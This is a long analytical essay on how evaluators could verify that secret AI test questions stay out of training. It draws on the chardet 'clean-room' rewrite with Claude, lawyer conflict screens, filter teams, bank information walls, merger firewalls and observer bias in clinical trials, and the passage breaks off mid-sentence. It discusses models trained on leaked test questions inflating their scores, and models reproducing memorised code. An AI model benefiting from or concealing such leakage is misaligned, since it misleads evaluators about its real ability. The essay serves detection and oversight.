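On 3 March 2026 Dan Blanchard released version 7.0 of chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim had published the original in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. Blanchard, the maintainer for more than a decade, had wanted to change the licence for years. He completely rewrote the library with Anthropic's model Claude and released it under the much looser MIT licence.

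Pilgrim objected the next day, arguing that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no new rights. Blanchard conceded that the separation of a traditional clean room "did not exist here", but argued that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show this directly by measurement. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces his figures. JPlag, a plagiarism detector for source code, found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0 and the previous release, while other pairs of releases scored 80–93%.

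Blanchard also said that he wrote a design document, started in an empty repository without access to the old source, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and reviewed everything it produced. His published plan was detailed enough for Willison to notice a flaw in the process. Claude had looked at one file from the old project, a list of character sets and their properties.

Blanchard relied on a comparison of the finished products, the kind of evidence that decided *Altai*. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, explains why that may not be enough. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a detector would find little similarity, yet most people would say the translation derived from the original. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) makes the same objection in its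 title. The court in *Altai* compared structure as well as text, which is a harder test than JPlag's.

Willison also quotes an opposing view from Richard Fontana, a lawyer who co-wrote the current versions of the GPL and LGPL. Fontana saw no basis for requiring the LGPL on version 7.0, because nobody had identified protected material that survived in it. His argument is sound for copyright, where the accuser has to show what the other side took, but it is less useful for judging whether information crossed a barrier, since information can shape work without leaving recognisable text.

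Claude had very probably trained on chardet, which is a harder problem. The model is the second team, the one that writes the new code, and emptying the workspace does not remove what it learned in training. This weakens the claim in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that an AI rewrite is "clean-room by construction", or at least plausibly defensible as one. *A Low Similarity Score* adds that a coding agent can often read the original while it works, if the code is public or someone names it in the prompt.

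*E2E-SWE* (2026) gives an idea of how much a model can carry over from training. In this test, AI agents had to build 186 working programs from specifications, each based on a public repository that may have been in their training data. The researchers cut the generated code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (words and symbols) and counted how many also occurred in the original:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

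Here $G_{12}$ is the collection of runs in the generated code and $R_{12}$ is the collection in the reference code. Three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks (13–16%) and 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models did not exceed 50% on any task.

NEC argued that the task dictated the code. That is hard to argue here, because the eight other models had the same specifications and wrote different code. They serve as a control, as NEC's clean-room engineer did, but this time the comparison suggests copying from memory. The eight models may still have learned from the same repositories and reproduced less of the wording. Even programs with a large overlap often failed the task.

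A human engineer can swear that he has never seen the original program, but a model that may have trained on it cannot serve as a clean team in the traditional sense. After a developer used Claude Opus 5.5 to build what he called clean-room replacements for seven Adobe programs, Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, asked the model about its abilities. Its reply included the caveat that it cannot always tell whether its code resembles code from its training, and so cannot guarantee "clean" output. The closest equivalent to a clean team would be a model whose training data demonstrably excludes the original, or one whose training ended before the original existed.

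No court has settled the matter. Pilgrim's objection was a public complaint, not a lawsuit, and in November 2026 Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* still predicted litigation over AI-made clones. Evaluators have reason to care now, because many of them use language models to write or rephrase questions or to mark answers. A model trained on secret questions cannot set them aside on instruction, and deleting the files afterwards doesn't change what it learned.

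### Law firms: when a screen comes too late

A lawyer who moves to a firm on the other side of a case may know the old client's secrets. Rule 1.10 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a template that each state adapts, by default applies one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm. Since 2009 it has made an exception for conflicts that a lawyer brings from a previous firm. The new firm may keep the case if it screens the lawyer in time and gives that lawyer no part of the fee. It must also promptly notify the former client in writing and describe the screen. If the client asks, the screened lawyer and a partner must certify at reasonable intervals that they are complying.

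The firm does not need the former client's consent, which is why some states are stricter. California, for example, allows such a screen only if the lawyer did not substantially participate in the earlier matter. The exception does not let a firm represent both sides of the same dispute at once.

Courts have decided many of these cases on when the safeguards were put in place. In *LaSalle National Bank v. County of Lake* (1983), a lawyer who had worked for the county joined the firm that was suing it. The firm screened him only after the county asked the court to disqualify it. He swore he had disclosed nothing, but the federal appeals court in Chicago disqualified the firm. The court presumes that colleagues share what they know, and a firm has to rebut that presumption with specific measures it took when the conflict arose.

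The same court accepted a screen in *Cromley v. Board of Education* (1994), in which the plaintiff's lawyer had joined the firm defending the case. The new firm had kept him away from the files and from any discussion of the case, and the lawyers involved confirmed this under oath. Lawyers in *LaSalle* had also given sworn statements, but their firm had no working screen. The *Cromley* court listed measures that had worked in earlier cases, including telling everyone in the firm about the ban on sharing information, locking the files and giving keys to only a few people, putting codes on the computer records, and denying the screened lawyer any share of the fees.

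In *Bolkiah v. KPMG*, decided in December 1998, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a more elaborate information wall. The accounting firm KPMG had helped Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei with a private lawsuit. The project involved 168 of its staff, earned about £4.6 million in fees and gave KPMG detailed knowledge of his finances. A few months after it ended, the Brunei Investment Agency, a KPMG audit client that the prince had once chaired, hired the firm to trace missing money. The inquiry was likely to turn against the prince. KPMG considered him a former client, took the job without asking him and put a wall around the new team.

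Lord Millett, who gave the leading judgment, divided the burden of proof. The prince had to show that KPMG held confidential information of his that might be relevant to the new job, and that the new client's interests might be opposed to his. KPMG then had to show there was no real risk of the information reaching the people working on that job. A risk counted if it was real rather than fanciful, even if it was small.

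KPMG had picked people for the new job who, it said, held none of the prince's secrets, and it kept their papers and computer files separate. The wall failed because it divided a single department. Many people had worked on the first project, team membership kept changing, and people on opposite sides of the wall were used to working together, so information could leak even if everyone was honest. Lord Millett said that an effective wall should normally be an established part of how a firm is organised. KPMG had set up its wall just for this job, and the main evidence that it worked was sworn statements from the people inside it. The Lords restored an order that stopped KPMG from doing the work.

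Lord Millett's examples of what an established wall involves included separate departments that even eat separately, repeated training, strict rules and records for anyone who crosses the wall, compliance officers and disciplinary penalties. Banks had developed most of these measures under securities law. English judges have since accepted fewer safeguards when there was less to contain. In *Koch Shipping v. Richards Butler* (2002), the Court of Appeal allowed a law firm to continue acting because only one lawyer had brought the information to the firm, which had promised to isolate her.

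An AI company is more like KPMG's forensic department than the firm in *Koch*. Engineers move between projects, share code and chat channels, and often help with both training and evaluation. If such a company receives a secret test and quickly names a few people to guard it, their assurances should not be enough under the reasoning in *Bolkiah*. Placing the burden of proof on the developer, as *Bolkiah* placed it on the firm, would also suit held-out tests. The developer has the logs and knows who worked on what, so it can show that nothing leaked far more easily than the evaluator can show that something did.

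### Filter teams: the government sorts its own evidence

When American investigators seize a lawyer's files, they are likely to find privileged communications with clients, which prosecutors may not read. The Justice Department often gives the files first to a filter team (or taint team) of government staff who are not working on the case. The team removes the privileged documents and passes the rest to the prosecutors. The government, which is the defendant's opponent, therefore sets up and runs the barrier that protects the defendant.

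The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, objected to this in October 2019. Agents had searched a Baltimore law firm because they suspected one of its lawyers of obstructing an investigation into a client. They took about 52,000 of the lawyer's emails, and by the firm's count 99.8% had nothing to do with that client. Many concerned other clients whom the same prosecutors' office was investigating or prosecuting. The filter team consisted of prosecutors from another branch of that office, support staff, and federal tax and drug agents.

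The court stopped the filter team's work and had a judge review the documents instead. In its view, deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, and a magistrate had wrongly handed it to one of the parties. The magistrate had also approved the plan before the search, without hearing from the law firm or knowing what the agents would take. The plan also let non-lawyers decide that a document was not privileged and send it to the prosecutors. Because the court objected to who was sorting the documents, its objections did not depend on proof of a leak, and the government could not have answered them by showing that its staff were careful.

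Some filters have also leaked. In the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, recordings of his conversations with his lawyers reached investigators despite the filter. An appeals court cited that failure in 2006 when it refused to let a government team make the first selection of documents in another case. In the healthcare-fraud case against Philip Esformes, prosecutors read material from the office of a lawyer who worked for him. A magistrate judge called the prosecution's conduct deplorable, but the case went ahead without the privileged documents and Esformes was convicted.

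After the FBI searched Donald Trump's Florida home in 2022, the government's filter team reported that investigators had, at least twice, seen material that should have gone through the filter first. The government's lawyers said this showed the process working, because the investigators had noticed the problem and sent the documents back. A trial judge was not convinced, but an appeals court later threw out her order, ruling that she had no jurisdiction. Reporting a leak is better than hiding it, but the investigators had already seen the documents, and any leaks that nobody reported would remain unknown.

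Courts have not banned filter teams. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Atlanta approved an arrangement that let the documents' owners review them first and mark what they considered privileged. The filter team could dispute those choices, but investigators could not see a disputed document until both sides agreed or a judge ruled.

Evaluators who test a commercial model through the developer's servers are in much the same position as the Baltimore law firm, even if the developer promises that a separate team will remove the questions from the logs before anyone uses the logs for training. The Atlanta arrangement suggests a better order. The evaluator would first mark which records belong to the test, the developer would keep them all out of training, and a third party would settle any disagreement before the developer could use a disputed record.

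### What each kind of proof would mean for a held-out AI test

The strongest barrier for an AI test is set up before any exposure, by fixing the model first and writing the questions afterwards. The developer deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and the evaluator then finishes the test. The developer cannot have trained that model on questions that did not yet exist. This works once for each model, because the next one may be trained on whatever leaked from the first round. If the questions already exist, the fallback is Altai's approach, in which the developer would have to find people, data and a model that the leak had not reached. That may mean going back to an earlier version of the model.

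The list of named people would cover the question writers, the engineers who run the test and everyone at the developer who can read the server logs. When someone moves from the testing group to a training team, the developer could follow Rule 1.10 by notifying the evaluator and periodically certifying the screen. The list should also include any AI model that has processed the questions. After chardet, it would be odd to list a contractor who rephrased a question but not a model that did the same work.

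**Access records.** Intel used Kaneko's sparse notes against NEC. In the chardet case, the detailed plan revealed a breach that the maintainer's summary had left out. A useful log for a secret test would be made before any dispute and would show who opened which questions, when, and from which account. The developer should not hold the only copy. Like the Brewer–Nash model, a log does not capture what people remember or say.

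An engineer can swear that he did not look at the test questions, but no one can swear to the contents of a training set with trillions of words unless someone has searched it. A statement from the person who ran that search, describing the method and results, is stronger evidence than a general assurance from an executive. Courts can punish people who lie under oath, but an evaluator usually has only a contract, which needs to say what happens if a statement turns out to be false.

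An evaluator can run the equivalent of NEC's experiment, a comparison of outputs, by writing a second set of questions to the same specification and checking whether the model does worse on it. Suppose a model scores 82% on 1,000 secret questions and 70% on 1,000 new ones. The new questions may be harder, so the evaluator also tests several models that were finished before anyone wrote either set. If those models score only 2 points lower on the new questions, difficulty accounts for about 2 points of the 12-point drop and leaves about 10 unexplained. Chance would rarely shift the gap by more than 4 points on sets of this size, so the evaluator would have good reason to ask for the logs.

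A small gap would be weaker evidence, for the same reason as a low JPlag score. A developer who trained the model on many close variants of the secret questions could raise its score on both sets equally. The comparison would detect a model that had memorised the questions, but it could miss one whose developer had used them to choose its training material.

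## Evidence of leakage in banks and merged companies, and how regulators check

Banks provide better evidence of leakage than court cases, which each examine one suspected leak and rarely establish exactly what crossed the barrier. Banks' barriers are permanent, and when a secret gets through, someone usually buys or sells shares, leaving a record of the date and price. Researchers have used those records to look for leaks around thousands of events.

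### How a bank's wall works

A bank's ethical wall separates its private side, which learns companies' secrets through loans and takeover advice, from its public side, which trades shares and advises investors. In the United States, section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to establish, maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of inside information. Those policies must be "reasonably designed" for the firm's business, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. A firm that lacks such policies or doesn't enforce them can therefore break this law even if no information leaks.

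Suppose a bank agrees to advise a steelmaker that wants to buy a rival. The deal team tells the control room, a compliance unit that tracks which employees have confidential information. The control room puts both companies on a watch list, which traders never see. Traders carry on as normal while compliance staff look for unusual trades in the two companies' shares. Later the bank may move the companies to a restricted list, which limits or bans trading in them. Traders can see that list, and one who finds an obscure steelmaker on it can guess that a deal is coming, so banks usually start with the watch list.

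Sometimes the deal team needs a trader's advice, for example on what price investors would accept. Compliance staff can then approve a wall crossing, in which the bank tells the trader the secret, records the time and the trader's name, and bars the trader from dealing in those shares until the news is public.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a bank may keep trading a borrower's shares while its lending department holds inside information about that borrower, as long as effective internal barriers keep the information from the traders. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) tested whether German banks' barriers were effective.

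### How to find a leak without seeing it

Outsiders can't hear what loan officers tell traders, so the researchers looked for trades that would make sense only if the two had talked or shared information some other way. They used 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, that 47 banks made between 2012 and 2017.

1. They worked out who could have known. The German central bank keeps a register of large loans. A bank counted as a company's relationship bank if it was the largest lender or had made at least a quarter of the company's loans.
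2. They listed 39,994 news events at 618 listed companies and picked out unscheduled ones, such as profit warnings and special dividends. A skilled analyst can prepare for a scheduled earnings announcement but has much less chance of predicting a surprise.
3. For each bank and event, they subtracted the shares the bank had sold in the previous two weeks from those it had bought.
4. They compared the relationship bank with other banks before the same event, and with its own trading in companies in the same industry that were not its borrowers.
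5. They checked whether the bank had traded in the profitable direction and reversed the trade after the news.

The main comparison is a regression:

$$N_{be} = \beta_1 R_{be} + \beta_2 (R_{be} \times P_e) + \gamma_e + \gamma_{bs} + \varepsilon_{be}$$

Here $N_{be}$ is bank $b$'s net purchases before event $e$, in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the company's shares. $R_{be}$ is 1 for a relationship bank and 0 otherwise, and $P_e$ is 1 if the news was good and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma_e$ accounts for whatever affected all banks equally before that event, $\gamma_{bs}$ accounts for the bank's usual habits in industry $s$, and $\varepsilon_{be}$ is the unexplained remainder. If the wall works, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ should both be close to zero.

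For unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2%, $\beta_1$ was −0.096 and $\beta_2$ was 0.307. Relationship banks therefore sold about 0.10 basis points more than other banks before bad news and bought about 0.21 basis points more before good news (the sum of the two coefficients). For smaller surprises, neither coefficient was distinguishable from zero.

These amounts are small. At the average company in the sample, worth €2.2 billion, 0.21 basis points is about €47,000 of shares. The average includes many zeros, because banks traded in the two weeks before an event in only 19% of cases.

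The direction of the trades is easier to interpret. A bank trading at random would trade in the right direction before an event and then reverse the trade afterwards 25% of the time. Banks without a lending relationship did so 25.8% of the time around the larger surprises, barely better than chance. A lending relationship raised the figure by about 6 percentage points.

Haselmann and colleagues also valued the banks' positions every day, which captures profits made outside those two-week windows. Banks earned about €400,000 more per quarter on each borrower's shares than on other shares. The estimate doubled, but was statistically less certain, when the researchers compared the same bank's profits on the same company's shares during and outside the lending relationship. A relationship bank had 11 borrowers on average, so the two estimates imply extra profits of between €4 million and €9 million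 a quarter.

### Skill or secrets?

The researchers found no significant trading advantage before a bank's first loan to a company or after the final repayment. An advantage should appear in both periods if banks simply lend to companies they understand well and trade those shares well for the same reason. The advantage was also about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when the borrower had just given the bank new information.

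Another test used events involving two companies, such as mergers, where the bank lent to only one. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to make a well-timed trade in the non-borrower's shares around the joint event. It had no advantage around that company's other news. An advantage that appeared only when a borrower was involved is hard to explain by trading skill.

The researchers still infer the leak from its effects, and five banks account for 83% of the lending relationships, although the results hold when any single bank is left out. The comparison may also understate the leakage. The researchers cite evidence that German banks pass on news of mergers to other banks in their lending syndicates, so some of the banks treated as uninformed may have known too.

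### The people above the wall

Inside information could leak through a bank's risk managers. Banking rules require a central risk unit to see the whole bank's exposure, so it knows about both the loans and the trades. The unit might learn that a borrower is about to issue a profit warning while the bank's traders hold a large stake in the company. If it then lowers the traders' limit for that share, they can guess why without being told.

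The trades partly fit this explanation. Relationship banks that held a borrower's shares tended to sell before bad news, and those that had bet on the share price falling tended to buy before good news. But some banks that owned the shares bought more before good news, which a risk manager trying to reduce exposure would have no reason to encourage.

An AI company could leak information about a test in the same way. A research director who knows that a model did badly on a secret chemistry test might move staff and computing power to chemistry. The engineers would learn what the test covered without seeing any of the questions.

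Some of the banks' behaviour looks deliberate. They used more trades to build their well-timed positions in borrowers' shares, which made each trade less conspicuous. The pattern of well-timed trading also disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, disclosed in those years involved price moves that large. Both findings have innocent explanations. Splitting an order avoids pushing up the price, and very large price moves are rarer, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

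Other traders seem to have been suspicious. In private deals, where each side knows who the other is, relationship banks got worse prices when trading their borrowers' shares. The difference was a little over a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

### Other studies, including one that found little

Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, studied investment firms that held both loans and shares. When a company renegotiates a loan, it gives its lenders private information. The researchers used regulatory filings to identify the firms that took part in a renegotiation, then followed their trades in the borrower's shares. Those trades beat other managers' trades, and trades in other stocks, by about 5.4% a year.

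That result shows that lenders profited from access, but it is weaker evidence about walls, since an investment firm may not have had one. The data were also coarse, because Ivashina and Sun inferred trades from quarterly reports of what each firm owned. They could not tell whether a firm bought the day after the lenders' meeting or two months later.

*Inside Brokers* (Li, Mukherjee and Sen, 2017) investigated a subtler leak. When American executives sell certain shares in their own company, they must file a form that names their broker. The researchers matched those brokers to stock analysts and mutual funds in the same financial group. After an executive had sold through the group, its analyst's earnings forecasts for that company were 10–20% more accurate than other analysts'. A strategy that copied the affiliated funds' unusually large trades in the company's shares earned an extra 0.55–0.60%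 a month over the following quarter.

By then the sale itself was public. The broker might also know whether the executive had placed the order a year earlier or rushed it through after a board meeting. The advantage disappeared when the analyst changed jobs or the executive changed brokers, so a general talent for forecasting is unlikely to explain it. Still, the form covers only some sales, and much of what the broker knew may not legally count as inside information. A bank could follow every rule about its watch list and still leak this kind of context.

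Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, found little evidence of leaks. They used records of which broker handled each trade to check whether investment banks' clients profited from what the banks had learned by advising on takeovers, selling new shares or lending. After trying several approaches, they concluded that institutions are reluctant to use inside information "in traceable manners".

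This null result deserves as much weight as the positive results, because Griffin and colleagues had more detailed data than many of the earlier studies they questioned. It doesn't contradict the German findings, though, because it covers trades by clients and by market-makers, who stand ready to buy and sell for others, while the German study included trades that banks made for their own profit. A bank has more reason to use a secret itself than to give it to a client. Clients could also have traded on tips through a different broker, where this kind of test would probably miss those trades.

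*The Relevance of Broker Networks for Information Diffusion in the Stock Market* reports that after a well-informed investor made a large trade, other clients of the same broker placed similar trades unusually often, which suggests that the broker had tipped them off. This did not happen when the investor belonged to the broker's own group. The brokers seem to have been able to keep trades secret when a leak would have cost their own company money.

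### What American examiners found

Regulators can go inside a firm and inspect its information barriers. In September 2012, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2012) published a report on how brokerage firms handle confidential information. Shearman & Sterling (2012), another law firm, called it the first comprehensive statement of the agency's views on the subject in more than two decades. SEC staff had examined six of the largest firms, and examiners from the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, had examined another 13.

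Proskauer's summary describes a lot of undocumented contact between people who held inside information and people who traded. Some senior executives were considered "above the wall" and received inside information with no record or restrictions, though many of them also managed sales and trading. At other firms, compliance staff approved a formal wall crossing but never looked closely at the trades that followed.

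Some firms added a company to the watch list only after a client signed a formal contract, even though the bankers already knew about the deal. Others removed a company when the deal became public, while their bankers were still working on it and could learn new secrets. Some firms also did not systematically review employees who moved from the private side to the public side.

Some private areas also had glass walls, so people outside could see information they were not supposed to have. Some firms checked who had sent and received an email but not its contents, and some did not monitor chat rooms. Online document rooms recorded who had opened each file, but firms did not always keep those records after a deal closed. When surveillance software flagged a trade, some compliance staff noted only that they had reviewed it, so examiners could not tell whether anyone had investigated.

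The examiners were checking controls, so the weaknesses they listed do not show how often secrets leaked or how much anyone earned from them. The trading studies can detect a leak but not how the information got out. The two kinds of evidence come closest to matching on the executives above the wall, who could see information from both sides, as the German risk managers could, but were supervised less.

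### Fines for a weak wall

American regulators can bring a case without proving that anyone traded on inside information. A law similar to section 15(g) applies to investment advisers, and in May 2020 the SEC used it against Ares Management, a private equity firm. Ares had lent money to a public company and placed a senior Ares employee on its board. That employee still took part in Ares's decisions about trading the company's shares. After Ares received potentially important inside information, it bought more than a million shares, or 17% of those available to the public.

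The SEC faulted Ares's compliance staff for approving the purchases without properly asking and recording whether the director and the deal team had inside information. Ares paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not have to show that the information caused the purchases, which would have been much harder.

In September 2024 Marathon Asset Management paid $1.5 million because its policies did not deal adequately with inside information that advisers might pass on to it. Marathon had joined groups of creditors negotiating with companies in financial trouble, and the groups' advisers could receive inside information from those companies. The SEC did not accuse Marathon of insider trading.

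In 2023, the SEC sued the trading firm Virtu in a case involving section 15(g). The SEC alleged that for more than a year almost anyone at Virtu, including those who traded for the firm's own profit, could look up details of customers' trades in a database. It said that staff widely shared two generic usernames and passwords for the database. Shared passwords let the wrong people in and make it hard to find out afterwards who they were.

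An AI evaluator could write the same principle into its contract with a developer. Failing to keep access logs for secret questions, or letting staff share an account, would be a breach even if nobody could show that a question had reached the training data.

### Firewalls after a merger

Competition authorities sometimes order a company to build an information wall as a condition of a merger. Before Broadcom bought Brocade in 2017, it supplied chips to both Brocade and Cisco, which competed in switches that connect servers to storage in data centres. Broadcom knew Cisco's confidential plans, and the purchase would make it the owner of Cisco's rival. The US Federal Trade Commission allowed the purchase on condition that Broadcom restrict Cisco's information to an identified group of employees, with separate facilities and a separate computer system. The Commission also appointed a monitor.

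Other walls exist before the merger, and a court has to decide whether to trust them. In 2022 the US government tried to stop the health insurer UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare, which processed claims for competing insurers. The government argued that UnitedHealth could use its rivals' data against them. Judge Carl Nichols rejected that argument, relying on the company's existing firewalls, its executives' testimony and the business it would lose if customers stopped trusting it. The House of Lords trusted KPMG's wall much less in *Bolkiah*, but KPMG had to show that no real risk remained, whereas the US government had to show that the merger would probably harm competition.

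In Europe, a monitoring trustee usually checks such promises. The company pays the trustee, but the European Commission must approve the appointment and treats the trustee as its "eyes and ears". A trustee can read the rules, interview staff, inspect access permissions and logs, and follow up complaints. With enough technical help, a trustee can also check which databases a piece of software draws data from.

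Logs still do not record conversations, and even a complete record of who opened a file does not show how they used what they learned. An engineer who has seen a rival's design may decide not to pursue an idea that would have wasted six months, which leaves no project for anyone to inspect.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon runs an online marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own products there. It can see which of these sellers' products are selling, at what price, and how many people look at them. Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own-brand products.

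In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had found ways around the policy. One had used a detailed sales report on a car-boot organiser made by a small company called Fortem. Amazon let staff use aggregate data, which it defined as figures that combined at least two sellers. Fortem accounted for 99.95% of the sales in the report, but the report still counted as aggregate because the rest were Amazon's own sales of returned and damaged stock. That July Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told Congress he could not guarantee that the policy had "never been violated".

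The European Commission opened an investigation into Amazon in 2019 and analysed a sample of more than 80 million transactions and about 100 million product listings. In November 2020 it set out its preliminary view that sellers' private data flowed directly into the automated systems that helped Amazon's retail business decide which products to offer and how to price them. This leak differed from an employee opening a forbidden report because the software was working as designed.

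Amazon disagreed with the Commission's view but offered commitments, which became binding in December 2022 without a finding that Amazon had broken the law. For five years, its retail business may not use private data from independent sellers' activity on the marketplace. The ban applies to employees and automated tools and covers aggregate as well as individual data, which closes the gap in the old policy. A trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking a commitment.

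The automated part of that promise is easier to check, because a trustee can trace a pricing program's inputs and see whether they include sellers' sales figures. If an employee recommends selling car-boot organisers, it is much harder to tell whether the idea came from a shop window, public reviews or a sales report seen years earlier. AI training is more like the pricing program, because the data goes in as files that someone can search. Decisions about what data to collect are harder to trace, like the employee's recommendation.

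### What trace would leaked test questions leave?

A share trade is unusually useful as evidence. It has an exact time, and the law requires the bank to report it to someone else. Later news shows which way an informed person would have traded, and other banks' trades show what uninformed people did. A developer who trains a model on leaked questions also creates dated records, including server logs, copies of the training data and lists of experiments, but normally keeps them all in-house. Outsiders see only a new model with a better score, which may have many innocent explanations.

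An evaluator can recreate part of the German study's design by deciding in advance which questions to expose. Suppose it writes 2,000 questions and randomly splits them in half. It tests this year's model on the first half through the developer's servers and keeps the second half offline. Next year, it tests the new model on both halves. The exposed questions correspond to the borrowers' shares, the unexposed questions to the comparison group, and the date of the first test to the date of the loan.

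Because the split is random, neither half should be systematically harder, so the evaluator doesn't need to use other models to estimate a difference in difficulty. If the developer did not use the exposed questions, a model that gets about 75% right should have scores on the two halves that differ by no more than 3.8 points 95% of the time. A 10-point advantage on the exposed half would be strong evidence of a leak. The evaluator could also give both halves to the old model, which the developer finished before any questions were exposed. That model should show no advantage on the exposed half, just as the banks showed none before the lending began.

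A careful developer could keep the gain small, as the banks may have done when they avoided the largest price moves. The evaluator could not reliably detect a one-point advantage unless each half contained about 14,000 questions. It would also use up its unexposed half and need new questions for the following year.

To find smaller leaks, someone would have to compare the evaluator's records with the developer's. In Germany, BaFin had the trades and the central bank had the loans, but they had never linked the two sets for supervision. The suspicious pattern became visible only when researchers combined them. For a secret AI test, someone would similarly have to combine the list of questions and the dates they were exposed with dated copies of the training data. The developer could deposit those copies with a third party as it created them. Whoever held both sets of records would know the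 test and the training plans, and so would sit above the wall, as the banks' risk managers do.

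## Experiments on whether blinding holds, in science and in AI rating

The bank studies compared traders who could have known a secret with traders who could not. Medical researchers have made a similar comparison in a few trials, where two assessors judge the same treatment outcome but only one of them knows which treatment each patient received. A consistent difference between their verdicts shows how that knowledge affects the result.

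### Two assessors for the same patients

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 randomised trials with 4,391 patients. Each trial had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, and most outcomes required judgement. The researchers expressed each result as an odds ratio, the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the old one, so a lower ratio favours the new treatment.

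Dividing the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' in each trial gave an average of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Knowing the treatment therefore made the odds ratio look 36% better on average. With trials found up to 2024 included, the estimate is 29%.

The unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among patients on the new treatment, and 18% fewer in the comparison group. This uneven leniency distorted the comparison between the groups much more than equal leniency would have.

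The bias came from very few changed verdicts. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed it. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and 40 wounds fail to heal under the new treatment and 50 under the old. The odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (50/50), or 0.67. If an assessor who knows which treatment each patient received calls six of those 40 wounds healed, the odds ratio falls to 0.52, which makes the new treatment look 23% better. An AI evaluator who only checks how often graders agree could easily miss a bias of that size.

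The same problem appeared in trials that used rating scales. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 68%, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 14% to 230%). The largest gap came from a trial of two wrinkle fillers, in which the investigators who had given the injections saw an effect more than three times as large as blinded colleagues saw in photographs. Some of that gap may be due to photographs showing less than an in-person examination.

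A third review looked at how long patients went before an event such as a relapse. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit there too, with a ratio of 0.73.

All three reviews depend on trials that used two sets of assessors. Few researchers pay for this, and those who do may already suspect that judgement will be a problem. In the 2012 review, 15 of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure, and none had a clearly objective outcome such as death.

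### Why a larger study found no average effect

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, took a broader sample and were surprised by the result. Their study, MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same medical question. Each meta-analysis included both blinded and unblinded trials. The researchers compared the two kinds within each meta-analysis and then averaged the differences.

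For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18, so trials without blinded assessors did not report larger benefits on average. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective. Observer bias would produce the opposite pattern, but both estimates were very uncertain. When patients reported their own symptoms, the ratio for trials that had not blinded them was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34.

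MetaBLIND and the earlier reviews can both be right. The earlier reviews compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients, so only the assessor's knowledge differed. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may have had different patients, doctors and doses. For example, a trial run under ordinary hospital conditions might skip blinding and also find a smaller benefit because patients follow the treatment less strictly. This would offset some of the exaggeration from unblinded assessment.

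Some of the blinding may also have failed. Moustgaard and colleagues generally counted a placebo-controlled drug trial as blinded if it was described as double-blind. If the assessors had worked out who was taking the drug, an unblinded trial was counted as blinded, which would make the blinded and unblinded trials look more alike.

The treatments also differed, with drug trials making up 65% of MetaBLIND and procedures making up most of the 2012 review. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The ratios for individual trials in the 2012 review ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so some unblinded assessors were much harsher on the new treatment. Finally, the two studies' confidence intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so both are consistent with a modest average bias of 4–14%.

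Later work suggests a modest bias. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined 47 studies of the question in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. Unblinded assessors made treatments look better in comparisons both within trials (a ratio of 0.86) and between trials (0.82). Pitre and colleagues had moderate confidence in the first figure but low confidence in the second, because trials with and without blinding may differ in other ways.

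The effect of blinding can also depend on who is blinded. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no difference in reported side effects between trials with and without blinded assessors (a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials). But in one of its analyses, the ratio was 0.64 for trials that did not blind patients.

The reviews with two assessors are the better guide for AI graders, whose work also depends on judgement. An evaluator can easily repeat the experiment, because two graders can read the same answer.

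### How to check that people stayed blind

Researchers often say that their assessors were blinded without explaining how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, 18 of which relied on assessors' ratings. Researchers reported using blinded assessors in all 18, but in five they did not describe how they kept them blind.

One check is to ask people which treatment they think they received or assessed. Bang's index turns the answers into a number:

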